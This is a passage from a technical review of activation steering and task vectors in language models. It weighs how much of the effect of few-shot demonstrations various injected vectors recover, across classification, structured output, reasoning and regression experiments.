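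Raw recovery is 123%, but net recovery is −121% (3.5 / −2.9), even though the vector did best, because the demonstrations lowered the score below the baseline. The 53.2% that the classifier scored on the authors' real abstracts is a better reference point. The vector covers 3.5 of the 22.2 points between the baseline and that ceiling, or 16%.

Even this result may overstate how well the vector captures personal style. Popp and colleagues built the vector by subtracting the model's activity on its own abstracts from its activity on the author's abstracts, so it may partly carry a general shift toward human writing. They acknowledge this possibility for the study's trained methods, which scored about as well. The procedure also needed outlines of the example papers, which the few-shot prompt didn't include.

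### Comparing at equal quality

To avoid rewarding incoherent text, Heyman and Vandeputte adjust each vector's strength until its outputs are as coherent as those from a prompt. Their prompts contain only instructions, but the same control would work for prompts with demonstrations. The table shows how strongly the outputs express three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate) with an average-difference vector at one layer.

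| Model | Prompt | Vector, coherence equal to prompt's | Vector, coherence of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 74.8 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, raw recovery is 49% at equal coherence and 104% when coherence is allowed to fall to 80, so an experimenter who reported only the trait score could claim either figure. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering matches or exceeds prompting on personality traits, but coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Steering's advantage might well disappear if coherence were matched.

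Steering doesn't necessarily degrade the text at every strength. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), steering a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at a strength of 1 matched or exceeded prompting on the topic and sentiment of its summaries. A strength of 2 had a larger effect but degraded the text. In larger models, prompting matched steering with almost no loss of quality. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) proposes reporting the whole trade-off by finding the layers and strengths that most increase the target behavior while limiting the loss on capability benchmarks.

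The average share of prompted behavior that a vector recovers can also include inputs on which it has the opposite of the intended effect. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven shifted behavior in the intended direction on average, but often shifted it the other way on individual inputs.

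### Whether it is still one vector

An in-context vector is a single list of numbers, fixed before the query arrives, but each layer receives a different portion of it. For Llama 2 7B, it therefore amounts to 32 vectors the size of a task vector. Each layer also adds its portion at every token. This repetition is less of a concern because it applies the vector to more of the text without adding information from the demonstrations.

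The number of layers at which vectors are added often matters a lot. Brumley and colleagues found that in-context vectors had less effect when added at fewer layers, as did the original experiments. Heyman and Vandeputte trained constant vectors to imitate prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, trait scores at equal coherence were 57.4 with vectors at one layer and 95.8 with vectors at all layers.

Adding a vector at more layers can also make it much less effective. Popp and colleagues' vector scored 36.0% on validation data when added at layers 18 to 20, but 2.5% when added at all 36. At the layers they measured, each addition was about a third as long as the hidden state, and they suspect that the additions accumulate. The rescaling step in the original method limits this growth, which may be why in-context vectors still work when added at every layer.

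An in-context vector method injects one vector at each layer, so its high recovery does not show how much changing a single hidden state would recover. The single-layer vectors in Heyman and Vandeputte's table are a fairer test of one vector, and their raw recovery at equal coherence is between 32% and 49%.

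## Long outputs, open-ended generation and multi-step tasks

An in-context vector pushes every token of an answer in the same direction, which suits a constant quality such as politeness. But many answers have parts that need different operations, such as a list of items with a category after each one. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) tested task vectors on about three thousand tasks, many with longer answers, and found that a single vector works well on only a small subset of them.

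### About three thousand tasks from everyday instructions

The QuiteAFew dataset has 3,096 tasks, compared with 18 in Hendel and colleagues' experiments. It builds on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with sample inputs and answers generated by an OpenAI model. One instruction asks for a hyperbole, so "The house was very old" becomes "The house was older than the hills."

Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model, filtered the collection to keep instructions that have checkable answers and allow at least 30 different inputs. This excluded "What is the largest city on this continent?", because there are too few continents. Qwen-2.5-72B and a larger Qwen model then wrote at least 30 input-output pairs for each remaining instruction.

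Each test in Llama-3-8B uses eight randomly chosen pairs, seven as demonstrations and the eighth for the query. The experimenters inject a task vector from layer 15 at the arrow after the query, and the model then writes its whole answer with no further intervention. A judge model scores the answer's format and correctness separately, each from 0 to 10. The experimenters repeat this ten times per task and average the scores.

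Layer 15 was chosen because it gave the highest average correctness on 1,000 of the tasks, though that average was still below 3 out of 10. Scores on conversion, classification and analysis tasks improved clearly at that layer, while scores on editing and description tasks were about the same at every layer.

### Which tasks come close to few-shot quality

The examples below show both extremes. The zero-shot prompt evidently leaves out the instruction, since the model answers the translation query in English.

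| Task | Query alone | With vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a sentence about a novel into French | An English paraphrase | French, with "Ce livre" ("this book") | French, with "Le roman" ("the novel") |
| Label "World Cup football results" by topic | "A list of the" | "Sports" | "Sports" |
| Make "It's crucial to save water" an imperative | "Saving water is crucial." | "Save water." | "Save water." |
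| Sort "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type | "Banana, Shark, Pen" | The three words in three different orders | "Banana: Fruit, Pen: Writing Instrument, Shark: Animal" |
| Tag the parts of speech in "We love to travel in the summer" | The same sentence | The same sentence | The sentence with a tag after each word |

The difference may arise because once the model has written "Ce livre explore", those words indicate that French should follow. In the two failures, the model has to switch repeatedly between copying a word and labelling it, and a copied word doesn't indicate that a label is due. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because the French sentence is as long as the tagged one.

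In both failures, the answer with the vector starts with the same word as the few-shot answer, "Banana" in one and "We" in the other. Checking only the first token, as Todd and colleagues usually do, would count both as successes. It would also count the answers to the query alone as successes, so the measured gain would be zero.

For each task, Tikhonov and colleagues plot the gain in correctness over the query alone, g, and the remaining deficit relative to the demonstrations, d. Net recovery is g / (g + d), so a task with a gain of 6 points and a deficit of 1 has a net recovery of 86%. If there is no gain, net recovery is 0% whatever the deficit. They don't publish the average scores for the three conditions, so the overall net recovery is unknown.

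### Why format scores are higher than correctness scores

Answers produced with the vector consistently scored higher on format than on correctness. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the model may encode that the answer must be one of several classes, such as A, B, C or D, without being able to retrieve what each one stands for.

That may be true, but the scoring would produce a gap anyway. The judge is instructed to give a high format score to any classification label, even a wrong one, and to any yes or no answer to a yes-or-no question. A correct answer therefore almost always earns a high format score, but so can an entirely wrong one. In a rewriting task, repeating the input earns no correctness points but can look like a proper answer.

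The gap would be more informative if compared with the gap for a vector from a different task with the same kind of answer. If a vector from another two-label task produced the same format score, that score would provide little information about the task itself.

The judge can also make mistakes. The 2025 version doesn't name the judge model and reports no comparison with human scores. The judge sees one expected answer, itself written by a language model, and could mark down a good answer that differs from it. Such errors probably add noise to individual scores, but they seem unlikely to have caused the clear failures in the table.

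### A car description, token by token

To investigate the failures, Tikhonov and colleagues had Llama-3-8B turn descriptions of cars into structured records. One description is of a red Rolls-Royce Cullinan in Sydney, among details of its engine, seats and price. The correct output is

> {"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}

Seven demonstrations show the format, each with the same three attributes in the same order. Much of the punctuation is grouped into single tokens. For example, a colon and the quotation marks on either side of it form one token.

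At each step of the output, the experimenters replaced the layer-15 state at the current token with a state from the last demonstration's output. They tried each state from that output and recorded whether the model then predicted the correct next token. They also recorded the prediction without any replacement.

The paper's text explains the results using the red Cullinan, but the labels on its figure are for another car, a gray AMG GT in Vancouver. The figure's demonstration is a green car in Berlin with a model name that begins "F8". The figure shows the same pattern the text describes, so the paper seems to have mixed up its examples. The table follows the figure.

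| Correct next token | Without replacement | Demonstration states that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| {" | Wrong | None |
| color | Wrong | The one just before "color" |
| ":" | Right | Any attribute name |
| gray | Wrong | The one just before "green" |
| "," | Right | "green" or "Berlin" |
| city | Wrong | The one just before "city" |
| ":" | Right | Any attribute name |
| V | Right | The one just before "Berlin" |
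| ancouver | Right | None |
| "," | Right | "green", "Berlin" or "8" |
| model | Wrong | The one just before "model" |
| ":" | Right | Any attribute name |
| AM | Right | The one just before "F" |
| G | Right | None |
| GT | Right | None |
| "} | Wrong | None |

When none of its states are replaced, the model gets 10 of the 16 tokens right and misses the opening brace, the three attribute names, the color and the closing brace. Replacing its state with one from the corresponding point in the demonstration fixes four of these six errors. Such a state is a sub-task vector, because it governs one part of the answer. Replacement is harmful in the middle of a word. After "V", the model can continue with "ancouver" only from its own state, and replacing that with any state from the demonstration prevents this.

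The state at the demonstration's arrow, where task vectors are usually taken, never produces the right token at any of the 16 positions, not even the opening brace.

### The results over 100 descriptions

Tikhonov and colleagues then measured the average probability of six target tokens over 100 descriptions. In one condition, they injected a single vector at the arrow, and in another, they injected the matching sub-task vector just before each target.

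| Target | No injection | One vector at the arrow | Sub-task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Its value | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Its value | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Its value | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector has almost no effect, while the sub-task vectors raise the average from 0.17 to 0.72. The figure doesn't show probabilities with demonstrations in the prompt. Since those can't exceed 1, the sub-task vectors close at least two thirds of the gap (0.56 / 0.84).

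The values are better evidence than the attribute names. "Color" is the first attribute in every demonstration, so the copied state may contain little more than that word. But the values differ from car to car, so when the state copied from before "green" leads the model to output "gray", it must encode something like "give the color here", and the model then finds the color in the description.

The values of "city" and "model" have fairly high probabilities even without an injection. The experimenters evidently supply the correct preceding tokens at each step, because the model is scored on what follows "color" even though it gives that word a probability of 0.00. When the model reaches the city, it has already seen one complete attribute, which works rather like a demonstration inside the answer.

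### Whether the knowledge is distributed

Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that complex tasks rely on several specialized vectors, and that a single vector may lack critical information about the task. The judge's errors don't affect this part of the argument, because the car experiment measures probabilities directly. But the comparison is uneven, because the single vector is injected once, before the answer begins, and has to influence later tokens, while a sub-task vector is injected just before each target.

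A fair control would inject the arrow's vector at those later positions too. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* includes this control on tasks that chain different operations. In one task, the model must turn "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes" by giving an antonym, a capital and a French translation. The experimenters replaced the state at a comma in the zero-shot output, just before the next part of the answer. The table shows accuracy on that part.

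| Model | State from the colon before the answer | State from the matching comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

The colon plays the role of the arrow in these prompts. Injecting its state fails even right before the part that depends on it, so distance can't be the only reason the single vector fails. This also extends the finding beyond Llama-3-8B to six models from two other families. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, states at several labels also outperform one state at the last arrow, but that result concerns one-word answers.

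The matching comma's state restores only the part that follows it, with accuracy of at most 1.6% on any later part. Even for the next part, accuracy was lower than with a task vector for the same operation on its own. The researchers suspect that the full information is split between the colon and the commas.

The two experiments show that injecting the state before the answer doesn't make the model perform the later parts, and that injecting states from later positions often does. They don't show that the state before the answer lacks information about the later parts, since it may contain that information in a form the model can't use after an injection. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, the colon's state for antonyms alone differs from its state for antonyms followed by other operations, although both induce the antonym. Differences in vocabulary could account for some of this.

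In an ordinary few-shot run, the model computes these later states itself as it writes, while its attention heads can still attend to the demonstrations. Six successful injections therefore don't mean that the model prepared six vectors in advance.

### Why one early injection can fade

Suppose an experimenter replaces the state at the arrow with the vector after layer 15 of 32. The model predicts the first output token from that same position, so the vector feeds directly into layers 16 to 32, which produce the prediction.

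The model predicts the second output token from the position of the first. That position starts with the embedding of an ordinary word, and its attention heads can't read the state altered by the vector at the arrow until layer 16. If the prompt contained demonstrations, the heads could use them from the first layer on. This delay may matter a great deal, because function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers.

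The altered state at the arrow token doesn't weaken over time, because the model stores the keys and values computed from it and reuses them for every later token. But as the text grows, attention is divided among more positions. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the arrow 5% with 20 tokens in view and 0.5% with 200. Real heads are selective, so these numbers are only illustrative.

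After a single injection, a model can continue a task over several outputs when the words it has already generated indicate what comes next. In the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 experiments, this worked for some tasks, including tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a list. On the chained tasks, where each part needs a new operation, the injection induced only the first operation.

### Injecting again at every token

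Re-injection removes the delay, since every new position receives the vector directly at the chosen layer. It also keeps the vector at full strength however long the answer becomes. This should be enough for a constant instruction such as "write in French" or "reason step by step". But because the vector is the same at every token, it can't specify that the model should output the color now and the city next.

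Methods that re-inject a vector nearly always add it to the existing states, presumably because replacing every state with the same vector would erase the model's record of what it has just written. The results for the arrow's state in the car experiment suggest that replacement would work badly.

Additions can accumulate across tokens as well as layers. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* avoids this by changing the stored keys and values at the last prompt position once, in every layer, before the answer begins. Later tokens can then attend to the change in any layer, which eliminates the delay without repeated additions.

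*CoT Vectors* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of repeated addition can depend heavily on the vectors' strength. On arithmetic word problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 74.6% without a vector. With vectors added in all layers at every step, it scored 76.7% at a strength of 0.2 and 15.2% at a strength of 1.

### Vectors on arithmetic and reasoning benchmarks

Chain-of-thought prompting makes a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. A few studies try to replace it with a vector, but they mostly compare the result with a zero-shot prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. This comparison measures what the vector adds to an instruction, so the share of the few-shot effect that the vector recovers is still unknown.

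In *TEMPER* (2026), instruction-tuned models scored higher on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, with zero-shot chain-of-thought (80.9% on average) than with eight worked examples (74.9%). For such models, there may be no few-shot gain for a vector to recover.

*ELICIT* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tests vectors alongside the 16-demonstration prompts they come from. Its system keeps a library of task vectors and picks suitable ones for each query. With a library built only from mathematics tasks, Mistral's accuracy in mathematics rose from 2.6% to 21.3%. But the mathematics questions are multiple choice, with up to five options in one benchmark and ten in another, so guessing would score roughly 10% to 20%. Much of the gain could come just from getting Mistral to name one of the options. A one-letter answer also doesn't show whether a vector can guide a written solution.

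Wu and colleagues build their vector from worked solutions. They run the model on each question and its answer, with and without the solution in between, and take the difference in the hidden states at the answer tokens. They average this difference over up to 3,000 problems and add the resulting vector at one layer for every token the model generates. The table shows percent accuracy. MATH contains competition problems, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many fields.

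| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no vector | With vector | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, no vector | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.6 | 78.2 | 77.4 | 78.6 |
| MATH, easier problems | 69.9 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 63.2 |
| MATH, harder problems | 47.9 | 49.7 | 34.6 | 35.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 33.2 | 35.3 | 44.6 | 45.5 |

These gains are probably overestimates, because Wu and colleagues tested every layer and reported the best one for each benchmark. If an injection switches 8% of answers on 1,000 test problems between correct and incorrect, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 0.9 points. Choosing the best of 32 layers could then produce a one-point gain by chance, which is about the size of LLaMA's gain. Averaged over layers, accuracy with these vectors was below the baseline.

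The middle layers, which work best on one-word tasks, were the worst here. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the hidden states in those layers, which vary so much from problem to problem that their average describes none of them well. A transfer test in Qwen supports this explanation, since the vector from layer 6 worked better at layer 14 than layer 14's own vector did (75.3% against 66.3%).

The cache-editing method takes its vectors from few-shot prompts with and without reasoning steps. On GSM8K, the benchmark with the longest calculations, it raised average accuracy across six small models only from 49.0% to 49.1%, while a chain-of-thought prompt reached 50.9%. It gained more on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where it added 2.6 points and the prompt added 1.1.

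Much larger gains come from a learned task vector. In *Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a vector in a large model to stand in for the worked solutions, then trained a matrix to convert it for a smaller model. They injected the converted vector into the smaller model at one layer, at every token of the prompt and the answer.

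| Smaller model | GSM8K, no vector | With vector | MATH, no vector | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 66.9 | 38.1 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.5 | 71.9 | 53.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 86.3 | 86.2 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

The matrix doesn't account for all of the improvement, since a random vector with its own trained matrix brought the 1.5B base model to only 42.6% on MATH. But the baselines vary with the evaluation setup. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 61.5% on GSM8K here and 74.6% in Wu and colleagues' study, though both used zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts. Differences in wording, decoding and test questions account for this 13-point gap, which is larger than the vector's 10-point gain.

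### Failing to start and failing to carry through

A model can fail a word problem by never attempting a solution, or by attempting one and making a mistake. As a simple model, suppose it starts a solution with probability s and completes each of n steps correctly with probability p. Its accuracy is then

> s · pⁿ

With s = 0.60, p = 0.95 and n = 4, accuracy is 49%. Raising s to 0.95 increases accuracy to 77%, while raising p to 0.97 increases it only to 53%. A vector could therefore produce a large gain without improving any reasoning step.

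Qi and colleagues describe cases of both kinds from the 1.5B base model. When asked for the price of some erasers and pencils, the model repeats a fragment of text 502 times without the vector, but writes a complete solution and gets the right answer with it. In a problem about collecting insects, the model sets up the correct equation either way, but solves it correctly only with the vector. The vector can also cause errors. In a problem about chicken feed, the model with the vector works out the correct answer of 20 cups and then needlessly divides it by the number of chickens. In another problem, the model repeats a meaningless token 460 times, and adding the vector doesn't change the output at all.

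Qi and colleagues chose these cases for illustration and don't count how often each kind occurs. The instruction-tuned model gives better evidence of whether the vector improves the steps or only helps the model start. Judging by its high accuracy, this model rarely needs help to start, but it still gets 24% of MATH problems wrong. If the vector improved the steps, it should reduce those errors. Out of 4,800 answers, the vector corrected 183 and made 167 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 0.3 points. Most of the base models' gain may therefore come from help with starting, though the instruction-tuned model's remaining errors could also be harder to fix.

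The experiments on structured and chained outputs test more directly whether a single vector can induce a complete answer. In these experiments, it induces at most the first part.

Some tasks require several steps inside the model but only one word of output. Given "snake, gold, indigo", the model has to output the number of colors in the list. Task vectors from 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy on this task and on counting fruit in all three Gemma 3 models. The researchers suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, and that a state at one position may not capture or restart this process. Fading can't be the cause, because the answer comes immediately after the injection. Sorting the wrong answers would help locate the failure, since "three" would mean that the model had started to count and miscounted, while "snake" would mean that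 it never started.

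## Whether a trained vector closes the gap

A vector can score badly either because no single vector would make the model do the task, which is a limit of capacity, or because a suitable vector exists and the procedure missed it, which is a failure of extraction. Most of the vectors so far came from few-shot runs, so their low scores don't show which reason applies. Training a vector by gradient descent can rule out a capacity limit if it finds one that works. Failing to find one doesn't prove there is a limit, because the search may have missed a suitable vector.

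### Training the vector itself

Yang et al. add a vector θ to one hidden state and adjust θ by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. For a query x with correct answer y, the loss is

> −log p(y | x, θ)

Minimizing the loss makes the right answer to a bare query more probable. The training prompts contain no demonstrations, and nothing constrains θ to match the model's state in a few-shot run. Training lasts at most ten rounds of 100 examples and stops early if accuracy on held-out examples fails to improve twice in a row. The antonym task uses 240 word pairs for training and another 160 to decide when to stop.

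The seven main tasks are naming capital cities, giving antonyms, giving a word's first letter in uppercase, and four classification benchmarks: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), TREC (question types), and SNLI and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another). In five Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, a learned task vector at the last token of the middle layer averaged 76% to 83%. At the same layer, task vectors from eight-demonstration prompts averaged 28% to 43%, and function vectors averaged 20% to 52%.

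For three larger models, Yang et al. also give the accuracies needed for net recovery.

| Model | Query alone | Learned task vector | Eight demonstrations | Net recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.5% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 86% |
| Yi-34B | 14.8% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 100% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, few-shot accuracy is just under 80%. A learned task vector reaches 83.5%, a raw recovery of about 105%, while an ordinary task vector reaches 37.8%, a raw recovery of about 47%.

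Fixing the injection at the middle layer probably exaggerates the 46-point gap, because neither extraction method was designed for that layer. The learned task vector still beats both at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so the ranking does not depend on the chosen layer. On these tasks, the extracted vectors' low scores are failures of extraction, because a learned vector of the same size in the same place can produce the behavior.

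### What a classification vector has to supply

On classification benchmarks, a trained vector may not have to do much. A learned task vector in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B reaches 92.9% accuracy on SST-2. But when Kwon and colleagues restricted the same model's answers to the permitted labels, it classified 86.8% of SST-2 reviews correctly without a vector. The comparison is rough because the two studies' prompts differ slightly, but it suggests that the model can already judge a review and mainly lacks the information that the answer should be "positive" or "negative".

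Yang et al. have more direct evidence for this. They fitted a matrix that predicts how a vector added at a given layer changes the final hidden state, then used it to find a direction that raises the scores of "positive" and "negative" together. Injecting this direction gave about the same accuracy as the learned task vector at most layers. Since the direction favors both labels, the query presumably determines which one the model chooses.

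Yang et al. note that a matrix fitted to one vector's effect would simply reproduce that vector, so they fitted the matrix to randomly perturbed copies. It may still partly reproduce the original.

Transfer results between tasks support the same conclusion. A vector trained on SNLI, whose labels are "true", "maybe" and "false", scores 46.2% on RTE, which uses "true" and "false". On the other five tasks it scores 1.3% or less.

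### Where one vector works and forty don't

A learned task vector can work when injected at a position other than the last token. A vector trained for the fourth token of the query reaches 78.4% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, because later positions can attend to the altered state. Qwen2.5-32B is an exception, with accuracy falling from 75.6% to 36.0%.

Extracted vectors score only 2% to 3% at the fourth token in Llama-3.1-8B, but this comparison is not very informative because Yang et al. seem to take the vectors from the fourth token of the few-shot prompt. That token lies inside the first demonstration, before the model has seen enough to infer a rule.

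The choice of injection layer matters less for trained vectors than for extracted ones. Accuracy declines as injection moves toward the last layers, but it doesn't collapse as it does with task vectors and function vectors. In Llama-3-8B, a vector trained for layer 8 on SST-2 decodes to unrelated word fragments, and one trained for layer 24 decodes to variants of "positive" and "negative". Later layers evidently turn the early vector toward the labels, while a vector injected late must already point toward them.

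Adding more vectors helps little. In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector gives 83.5%, while separate vectors at the last five tokens, or at every fourth layer, give 82% to 86%. Doing both at once takes about forty vectors and gives 51.4%.

Limited capacity can't explain that drop, because setting all the vectors to zero except the one at the last token of layer 16 would restore the 83.5%. Training didn't find that solution, and Yang et al. attribute the drop to overfitting on the three word tasks. So when a learned task vector fails, another vector might still work.

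### Training only the mixture

A freely trained vector can point anywhere, including directions that never occur in a few-shot run. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, keep closer to the prompt. They average each attention head's output over prompts for a task and train only the proportions in which to mix these averages:

> v(ℓ) = Σ ω(ℓ, j) · ā(ℓ, j)

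Here ā(ℓ, j) is the average output of head j in layer ℓ, and ω(ℓ, j) is its learned weight. GPT-J has 448 such weights. Each layer receives its own v(ℓ), so the method injects 28 vectors rather than one.

Across 15 tasks with one-token answers, GPT-J's accuracy when prompted with only the query averages 3% without a vector, 24% with a function vector, 26% with a task vector and 41% with the learned mixture. Part of the mixture's gain over the function and task vectors probably comes from using every layer, since in-context vectors also use every layer and average 31%.

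These results don't show what share of few-shot accuracy the vector recovers. The study's five-shot prompts appear to contain shuffled outputs, as in Todd and colleagues' experiments, so there is no few-shot accuracy with correctly paired examples to divide by.

On sentiment, the learned mixture reaches 94.5% after five demonstrations and 10.9% on the bare query. Saglam and colleagues trained the weights on shuffled prompts, which already show that the answer is "positive" or "negative", so training did little to make the mixture produce those words. A single vector trained on bare queries does produce them in Llama-3.1-8B, so the 10.9% doesn't establish a limit.

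Kwon and colleagues provide a clearer case of useful vectors being badly scaled. They tested I2CL, which averages the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks and adds a scaled combination at every layer. With the default scaling, LLaMA-2-13B averaged 60.4% on their eight classification benchmarks, a net recovery of 5%. With scaling coefficients trained on labelled examples, it averaged 80.5%, a net recovery of 89%. In Qwen-3-8B, however, the same tuning raised net recovery only from 7% to 15%, so bad scaling doesn't always explain low recovery.

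### Numerical regression

When the task is naming capitals or classifying sentiment, the model already knows the mapping, and the vector has to select it. In linear regression, the rule is y = w · x, with weights w that change with each problem, so the model can learn w only from the demonstrations. Linear regression should therefore be a much harder test of what a vector can hold.

Saglam and colleagues pre-train a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on such problems, using prompts of up to about 40 examples. Its error rises when they give it up to 101 examples, because it never trained on positions that far along. Function vectors reduce the error somewhat on linear regression, while in-context vectors increase it. Training 96 head weights on prompts of 56 examples is enough to bring the error back to roughly its level at 40 examples.

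The model's final hidden states on the longest prompts are distributed differently from those at the prompt length where it performs best. The divergence between the two distributions falls from 1.10 without a vector to 0.65 with a function vector and 0.30 with the learned mixture.

But the demonstrations stay in the prompt, so the vectors may restore the model's ability to read a long prompt, and could do so in the same way for every w. Saglam and colleagues object that LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, brought no notable improvement with about 196,000 trained parameters. This is good evidence that the learned mixture does something LoRA doesn't, but it isn't evidence that the mixture contains w.

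Kwon and colleagues do remove the demonstrations. LLaMA-3.1-8B first sees 30 pairs written out as text, where each x is a list of six numbers. The entries of w and x are independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1, so always answering 0 would give an expected squared error of 6. With this as the baseline, the recovered share is

> (6 − error with vector) / (6 − error with demonstrations)

The error with demonstrations is 3.97. A task vector, with an error of 5.97, closes about 1% of the gap, and a function vector, with an error of 5.23, closes 38%. The linear map that Kwon and colleagues propose has an error of 5.13 and closes 43%. These shares are approximate because the sampled problems may not average exactly 6.

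Even the few-shot run is poor here, since 30 exact examples are more than enough to determine six weights. In a second experiment, a small random neural network replaces w · x. By the same reasoning, always answering 0 has an expected error of 3, which is lower than the model's error of 3.33 with demonstrations. The demonstrations give no improvement over that baseline for a vector to recover, so the ranking of methods on that task is weak evidence of which works better.

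### A new vector for every query

The linear map works at the final layer. Let h be the final hidden state for the query alone. The method adds Wh to it, with the matrix W chosen so that h + Wh comes close to the few-shot state for the same query. To find W, Kwon and colleagues run 256 unlabelled queries with and without 30 demonstrations. The columns of H are the zero-shot states, and the columns of Y are the differences between the few-shot and zero-shot states. The solution is a formula, with no gradient descent:

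> W = YHᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, and the constant λ keeps the entries of W from growing too large. Kwon and colleagues measure quality by the divergence between the two runs' probabilities. They prove that this divergence is at most a constant times the root mean squared distance between the hidden states, so bringing the states closer together limits how far the predictions can differ. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the map had the lowest divergence on all eight benchmarks.

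The table shows average accuracy on these benchmarks. "Best earlier method" is the best of four methods, including task vectors, function vectors and I2CL with default scaling.

| Model | Query alone | Best earlier method | Linear map | Few-shot | Net recovery, earlier method | Net recovery, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 69.8 | 77.6 | 84.7 | 44% | 73% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 69.7 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 39% | 61% |
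| LLaMA-2-7B | 60.4 | 68.3 | 71.2 | 75.9 | 50% | 69% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 83.0 | 46% | 85% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 70.8 | 75.5 | 82.7 | 38% | 62% |

The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 9.2% across eight benchmarks and five models, but that is the gain over the best earlier method for LLaMA-2-13B alone, which improved the most. The average gain across all five models is 5.7 points.

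The linear map closes much of the gap, but it produces a different vector for each query instead of using a single one. Rearranging the formula shows that each vector is a sum of the 256 recorded differences, weighted according to the query. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, W has nearly 17 million entries. More flexible maps do better still. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, replacing W with a two-layer network gives 77.7%, a net recovery of 74%, and a sixteen-layer network gives 79.4%, a net recovery of 83%.

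Kwon and colleagues conclude that a fixed vector can't capture how the effect of demonstrations varies between queries. Their evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which adding the average difference lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level. This result doesn't support such a general conclusion. A vector of zeros would have kept accuracy at the zero-shot level, so a better fixed vector than the average exists.

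The final layer is also the worst place to test a fixed vector. No attention or feed-forward block follows it, so the vector raises the score of "positive" by the same amount for every review. A fixed vector in a middle layer can affect different queries differently, because later layers combine it with the query.

*Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also uses a new vector for each query. This may well be a good way to avoid long prompts, but it can't show whether one vector is enough for a task. A vector made for the query "big" could simply encode the answer "small", in which case the rule for finding opposites would be in whatever produced the vector.

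### What a successful vector proves

Yang et al. show that a single vector can be enough to make a model name capitals, give antonyms or do common kinds of classification. They don't show that the model builds such a vector when it reads a prompt.

One reason is that the antonym vector uses 400 labelled pairs, counting those used to decide when to stop training, while the few-shot prompt contains eight. A more careful comparison would train the vector on the same eight pairs, though the vector has thousands of parameters and would probably overfit.

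The extra data seems to matter. When Yang et al. trained a vector for use alongside eight demonstrations, average accuracy rose from 81.9% to 88.4% in Llama-3-70B and from 81.3% to 89.7% in Yi-34B. If the vector contained only what the model already gets from eight demonstrations, it should have added little. Training a vector is fine-tuning with very few parameters, and Yang et al. present it as a rival to LoRA.

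Kwon and colleagues report an even clearer case of a vector that contains more than the model's own prompt provided. They adapted their map so that Qwen-2.5-72B could supply vectors for Qwen-2.5-7B. The smaller model's average accuracy rose from 73.6% with its own vectors to 80.0%, a net recovery of 97%. On the subjectivity benchmark Subj, it scored 90.2% with the transferred vectors and 76.0% with demonstrations, and the additional accuracy can't have come from its own processing of the prompt.

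Within a single model, however, the linear map avoids the problem of extra labels. Its 256 queries are unlabelled, so its only information about the right answers comes from the model's few-shot runs on 30 demonstrations. A better test would combine the two approaches by training one fixed vector in a middle layer to reproduce the few-shot probabilities without any correct labels. Success would show that one vector can replace those particular demonstrations.

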